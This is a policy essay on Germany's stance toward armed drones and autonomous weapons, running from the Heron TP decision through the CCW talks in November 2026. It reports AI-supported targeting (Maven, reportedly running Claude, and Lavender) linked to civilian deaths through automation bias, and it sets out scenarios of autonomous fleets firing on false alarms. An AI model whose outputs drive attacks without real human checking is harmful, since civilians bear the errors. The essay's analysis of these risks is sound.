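
In April 2022, six weeks after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Bundestag's budget committee approved the money to arm the Heron TP. A Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung text dates a change in German attitudes to the armed forces to the day of the invasion. The war does not explain the decision by itself, however, because the coalition had already promised to arm the drones in November 2021. The Greens, who had opposed armed drones in 2020, were now in government. The VDW appears to have issued no statement on arming the Heron TP, either during the dispute or after the approval.

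The 2025 coalition agreement, again between CDU/CSU and SPD, lists AI and drones, including armed ones, among the technologies the Bundeswehr should adopt. The government explained its policy on autonomy more fully on 1 April 2026, in a reply to 18 questions from the AfD (Deutscher Bundestag, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie*, Drucksache 21/5169).

The government distinguishes between weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It seeks an international ban on fully autonomous weapons, which it rejects, and international rules for weapons with autonomous functions. This two-tier approach is familiar from the UN talks. The word "ban" is plainer than *ächten*, the term used in 2018.

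The government said much less about purchases. The AfD had referred to a recently announced purchase of loitering munitions, but the government declined to confirm any of the facts in the introduction to the questions. Its answers give no contract, number or price. But the government called the introduction of AI-supported weapons necessary for the armed forces, and counted AI-supported loitering munitions among the means of credible NATO deterrence.

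The government did not define human control. The AfD had asked about large drone swarms, over which it thought meaningful human control would no longer be possible. The government answered that it saw no danger, because the Bundeswehr always uses AI in accordance with the law and its rules of engagement. When asked who is responsible under international law if a software error leads to an attack on civilians, it replied that this could only be assessed case by case.

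The missing definition matters most for weapons like Harpy. The government would want to regulate Harpy if the soldiers' choices before launch count as human control, but ban it if someone must also be able to stop the dive. The answer is compatible with both readings, so Germany could argue for a ban in Geneva while buying weapons that other supporters of a ban want to prohibit.

### The case for using autonomy

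Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues make the military case in their paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which came out of a workshop with 53 German and Estonian participants. They describe a Bundeswehr that struggles to detect small drones at low altitude, takes too long to decide, and spends too much shooting down cheap targets. AI would let one operator direct many drones. Opponents would then have to spend heavily to stop inexpensive machines, which should make an attack less attractive. The paper does not name Russia, but the Estonian participation strongly suggests that Russia is the opponent it has in mind.

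Its boldest proposal is for systems that operate and decide by themselves inside a fixed zone, an "engagement box". They would react quickly and be hard to jam, and a human could still intervene. The paper also calls for records that allow investigators to reconstruct decisions, and says that developers, operators and users, not algorithms, are liable for mistakes. It argues that a rigid reading of the precautionary principle is holding back innovation. The VDW's team had based its 2018 case for a ban on the same principle.

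The political scientist Frank Sauer takes a more careful line in another text from the foundation, *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*. He argues that Germany can regulate autonomy without putting itself at a military disadvantage. A frigate under attack from hypersonic cruise missiles has to defend itself automatically, since no sailor could approve each shot in time. The crew can still exercise control if it understands the system, can foresee its effects and remains accountable for them. When infantry use a loitering munition in a town, however, a person must select and engage the target.

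Sauer wants Germany to adopt this as a binding national guideline without waiting for the UN. The Bundeswehr would give up weapons that humans cannot effectively control and weapons that target people by their faces, gait or body heat. He argues that the Bundeswehr has no use for such anti-personnel systems, so it would lose little even if other countries accepted no limits.

The two texts conflict on the most important point, which is what the machine may decide. The 2026 paper does not say where commanders may draw an engagement box. A box around a stretch of open sea is close to Sauer's frigate example, but a box around a town would let the machine make the choice that he reserves for the soldier.

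### What the critics answer

Stock-market algorithms have set off sudden crashes by reacting to each other, and Sauer himself fears a similar "flash war" if armies no longer pause for human decisions in combat. When the AfD asked whether mass purchases of loitering munitions could start an arms spiral, the government answered that deterrence was essential and that it was working internationally for responsible use. The government thus explained why it wants the weapons but did not address the risk that both sides' machines might react to each other.

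Sauer also doubts that the machines are as good as their supporters hope. In 2022, he pointed to self-driving cars that ran stop signs after someone altered the signs with reflective tape. The example is now dated, since driverless taxis have entered regular service in American cities. But few people try to fool taxis the way an enemy would have reason to fool a weapon. If a cheap trick could defeat an expensive weapon, it would undermine the 2026 paper's cost calculation.

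Other critics do not accept a "human in the loop", a person who can intervene, as an adequate safeguard. In June 2026 more than 200 civil society groups and advocates took this position and called for an immediate halt to AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) reported. They argued that AI increases the speed and scale of attacks in ways that undermine the protection of civilians. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* addresses the demand to technology companies as well as states.

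One objection to the engagement box is that a person supervising one drone can watch what it sees, but a person supervising thirty, each deciding in seconds, has less chance to use the right to intervene. A supporter could answer that soldiers have long fired artillery into areas they cannot see, and that a drone with a camera may at least recognise a school bus. Whether it does so reliably enough needs to be tested, and the answer may differ between a convoy on an empty road and a van in a village.

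## Where the sides part, and what the evidence shows

### Is a human decision enough?

The German government will accept weapons that stay under human control and wants to ban those that don't. Critics reply that a person can formally make the decision and still have too little time or information to do more than agree with the system.

American forces used Maven, a targeting system supplied by the software company Palantir, in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven grew out of the Pentagon project that Google employees had opposed. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that the system had helped the military hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and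 over-reliance on AI. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its own findings.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. In June, The Next Web quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

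Only one of the reported causes, over-reliance on the software, is specific to AI. Old intelligence misleads people too. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and American officials blamed outdated maps. If officers ignored warnings about the school, that was a human failure, though a faster process may leave less time to notice a warning.

Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Rohrbach (2026) notes that time pressure makes it worse in *Maschine am Abzug*, an article for the German site netzpolitik.org. Her example is Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed people in Gaza as targets. Soldiers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name and often checked only whether the person was male. Maven's pace works out to one target every 86 seconds. That figure doesn't measure how long anyone looked at the school, because many officers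 work in parallel and may prepare targets long before a war.

In *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), the Bundestag's research service, which does not speak for the parliament, collects proposed criteria for effective control. They include understanding the system, being able to foresee its effects and intervene, monitoring it, and having someone who answers for the result. An officer approving a list of targets has full power to intervene but may not know how old the information behind an entry is.

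If the press reports are right, the Minab strike supports the critics' view of decision-support systems, because a human made the decision and that did not protect the children. But a single strike cannot show whether Maven causes more such errors than planning without AI, and the Pentagon's silence leaves even the cause of this one uncertain.

The Minab strike is even weaker evidence about autonomous weapons. Nothing in the reports suggests that a weapon chose the school by itself, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied. The strike also does not help decide between opponents and supporters of such weapons. Opponents could say that an autonomous weapon using the same old data would have hit the school too, with one less chance for somebody to object, while supporters could say that one with a good camera might have detected a playground and aborted the attack.

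### Do autonomous weapons make crises less stable?

The most detailed argument that they do comes from the physicist Jürgen Altmann of TU Dortmund, in his written evidence to a Bundestag subcommittee in November 2019. Altmann starts from the observation that armies do not need autonomous weapons against opponents who cannot threaten their remotely controlled drones. They want them for war against an equal. His central scenario goes like this:

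1. In a crisis, two such opponents keep fleets of autonomous craft close together, each watching the other for signs of an attack.
2. A supersonic missile covers five kilometres in about seven seconds. A fleet that waits for certainty may not survive to fire, so both sides program theirs to react fast.
3. One computer makes a mistake. It takes a reflection of the sun for the exhaust of a missile, or misreads a sudden movement, or simply has a bug.
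4. It fires "back" at an attack that never happened, and the other fleet now has a real attack to answer.
5. The exchange can start a war that neither government wanted.

Altmann adds that nobody can test the two systems together beforehand, since no army will share its control software with the enemy. Stock exchanges introduced an emergency stop after their first computer-driven crashes, but no authority above states could impose one in a war.

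Putting a person back in charge does not solve this problem, as Altmann himself points out. Someone supervising the fleet would have to hold fire when in doubt, and would lose the fleet if the attack were real. Deciding responsibly in a few seconds would be extremely hard. Greater distance would help more, because at fifty kilometres the same missile would take over a minute to arrive. That is still short, but it leaves time for a second sensor to check the first.

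He also describes a slower way that war could start. Swarms that arrive undetected and attack from all sides might disarm an opponent in one blow. A government that fears this has a reason to strike first, which makes a false alarm much more dangerous.

All of this is theory, because no two autonomous fleets have ever faced each other in a crisis. The evidence consists of analogies, and the best one is nuclear. Altmann counts about a dozen known Cold War cases in which warning systems wrongly reported missiles and one side began preparing its own. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged such a report to be a false alarm. The case shows that warning systems fail and that a person with a few minutes to think can catch the failure. It does not show how often autonomous craft would make the same mistake, or whether their programmers would let them shoot on a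 single doubtful signal.

Some evidence, however, supports Neuneck's remark that drones can make a clash less likely to grow. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because, he said, killing about 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But people had hours to consider that response, whereas in Altmann's scenario the machines return fire before anyone hears of the clash. The disagreement therefore depends on whether governments would delegate the decision to return fire, and so far their plans are mostly secret.

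Later work has not supplied the missing evidence. The Bundestag's Office of Technology Assessment also listed unintended escalation as a risk in its report no. 187 in 2020, but it based this assessment on existing research and expert opinions. Rohrbach's 2026 warning of "hyper wars" driven by ever faster chains of reaction is also a forecast. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but not yet on a large scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

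Altmann's prediction of an arms race is also an extrapolation, but it has stronger support because it starts from the actual spread of armed drones. By 2019, some 30 countries already had remotely controlled armed drones, and he expected autonomous weapons to spread faster because they would be more useful in battle.

### Can anyone define and verify a ban?

For years, a ban based on Germany's own definition would have covered almost no weapons. Under the Defence Ministry's 2014 wording, which Altmann reports was still in force in October 2019, a lethal autonomous weapon had to be meant mainly for killing people and be able to learn. In Geneva in 2018, Germany also named "self-awareness" as an indispensable feature of autonomy. Altmann objected that AI would not have self-awareness for a long time, while weapons that could select and attack targets without it might arrive within five to ten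 years. Harpy, which already existed, would have fallen outside the German definition because it attacks radars rather than people and needs no self-awareness to do so.

Altmann prefers the Red Cross definition, which covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. That includes the automatic guns that ships and camps use against incoming missiles, so he would exempt such close-range defences by name. This is legally workable, but every exemption gives governments an incentive to describe other weapons as defensive.

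Marcel Dickow, who led security research at SWP and coordinated an international expert panel on autonomous weapons, gave evidence at the same hearing. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Tagesordnungspunkt 1*, Dickow (2019) argues that a treaty should set out what people must do rather than start by defining the machine. He reasons that nobody can foresee how engineers will build autonomous functions, so any technical definition risks going out of date quickly. A treaty could, for example, forbid weapons from completing certain steps of the targeting cycle without human input.

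Dickow asks for control through both the weapon's design and the army's procedures. The design must give operators enough understanding of the situation and a way to intervene, and the procedures must make them use both. Control must also be close in time to the attack, because a target that was lawful at launch may no longer be lawful an hour later. For him, control therefore cannot end when a soldier switches the weapon on. Harpy would fail this test, and so would some of the engagement boxes envisaged in the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's paper. He also rejects a general exemption for defensive weapons, because armies use them in such varied surroundings.

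The weak point is that Dickow lets the exact form of control depend on the weapon and the situation. A government that wants to avoid restrictions can agree to that. Russia, for example, told a UN meeting in September 2026 that human control was important and that each state should decide its forms and methods, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Armies would also object that jamming the radio link could stop such a weapon.

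Negotiators have moved towards defining lethal autonomous weapon systems by function. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. It is difficult to tell whether a particular drone meets that definition, because that may depend on a software setting.

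In 2013, Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud developed a proposal to check what the human operator did rather than inspect the weapon's hardware. Armies would securely record the data from remotely controlled attacks. If a state were accused of letting a drone choose the radar truck in the village by itself, it could produce the record of what the operator saw and ordered, and investigators could check that nobody had altered it.

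This would be useful after a suspected violation, but in peacetime there are no attacks to record, so a fleet could carry an unused autonomous mode for years. A state at war may refuse to hand over its data, or say that the enemy destroyed it. A record also proves only that somebody pressed a button, not that they understood the target, so even the soldiers who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names would have left good records.

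Dickow does not claim to have a better method. He recommended that the German government fund research on how to verify human control, which implies that nobody knew how in 2019. A more modest safeguard would be to require a new legal review whenever an update changes what a weapon can do, but this was also controversial. Rohrbach writes that delegates in Geneva weakened or removed passages on applying existing law, including those on when a software update requires a new review.

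How much the verification problem matters depends on the purpose of the ban. States banned blinding lasers in 1995 without any system of inspection, and armies have largely kept to the ban. A rule against machines that hunt people could work in the same way if soldiers came to see such machines as disgraceful. Two navies in a crisis need a stronger assurance, since neither captain will switch off automatic fast reactions just because the other side has signed a treaty that no one can check. The verification problem therefore weakens the argument from stability, the one Altmann cares about most, more than any other.

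### Can states agree on a binding treaty?

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. Three informal meetings of experts led the 2016 review conference to set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group began work in 2017. When Altmann gave his evidence in 2019, 30 countries supported a ban, but Austria was the only EU member among them. He criticised the same contradiction between Germany's speeches and its diplomacy that Frey later described.

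In 2023, the CCW states gave the group the new task of drawing up "elements of an instrument" by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the result would be a treaty or a set of recommendations. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross called for states to finish negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026, as delegates recalled in UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*.

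The experts' draft followed the two-tier approach, which a group of states called "widely supported" in a *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). In the Red Cross version, which the Bundestag research service uses, the upper tier bans weapons with unpredictable effects and weapons that target people directly. The lower tier limits all others by type of target, area, duration and scale of use. The draft did not go that far, and *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by Stop Killer Robots, the international alliance that campaigns for a treaty, criticizes it for leaving out a ban on weapons aimed at people.

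After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. It includes a common description of the weapons and a requirement for human judgement and control. But Austria's delegate told the United Nations meeting that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute. Rohrbach names the United States and Russia, and lists among the deletions a reference to ethics, an explicit reference to human rights, and the requirement that a person check targets generated by AI, which was the rule most relevant to Minab.

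The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiations on binding rules but did not succeed. The states agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment that it will be binding, ABC News reported. Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a ban, but the United States was among those that refused, according to a Swissinfo report shared by the Lausanne law professor Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The Swiss foreign ministry, in a statement Ziegler also shared, called the mandate a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it watered down.

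Both descriptions are defensible. The group may now draft an instrument and has a deadline it did not have before. But Russia said in September that it saw no convincing reason for any new restriction, and it can still reject one in 2028. Ten days before the conference opened, the Bundestag research service judged a binding protocol rather unlikely, and the result gives little reason to revise that judgment.

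Most states support action on autonomous weapons. In October, 163 states backed a resolution on the subject in the UN General Assembly, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The alliance also counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. However, such General Assembly resolutions need only a majority and are not binding.

Germany's policy fits the two-tier approach, as the government explained in April 2026. Germany is also committed to working through the CCW, and its *Working Paper* (2024) calls the CCW's expert group the key international forum. Germany was not one of the seven countries that proposed negotiations in November. It left the initiative to others, but that does not prove that it opposed negotiations.

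The convention itself offers one way round the veto. Under Article 8, any state can propose a protocol, and if a majority of the 128 parties (65) agrees, the UN must convene a conference open to all countries. Stop Killer Robots had counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, one more than needed, but some of them might not want to do so against Washington's will. Article 8 also provides that such a conference adopts protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so the veto could return at the end.

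The alternative is a treaty outside the CCW, like those on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Willing governments wrote both without waiting for the great powers, and Germany joined. Such a treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter and come sooner. It could discourage banks and companies from supporting the weapons, and it would settle what Germany may buy. But the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of both earlier treaties. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes a campaign funder that also counts India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations. Countries that feel threatened may also leave, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine treaty since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

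People who think it wrong to let a machine kill still have reason to want a treaty among willing states, because it would stop at least its members from doing so. The treaty would do little for people worried about two fleets in a crisis unless the states that own the fleets joined. Anyone with that worry has to keep hoping for agreement in the CCW or seek a separate agreement between the great powers, which could be as limited as a minimum distance between autonomous ships.

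The eight VDW members who called for a ban in 2018 hoped to achieve it through a CCW protocol, but the association seems to have done little to pursue one in Geneva. No statement to the talks by the VDW or Pugwash has come to light, nor has any sign that the VDW belongs to Stop Killer Robots. Members of the Leibniz Society of Sciences, a learned society in Berlin, started a parallel appeal, the Potsdam Call of 2025. Even if individual VDW members signed it, that would not make it a VDW position.
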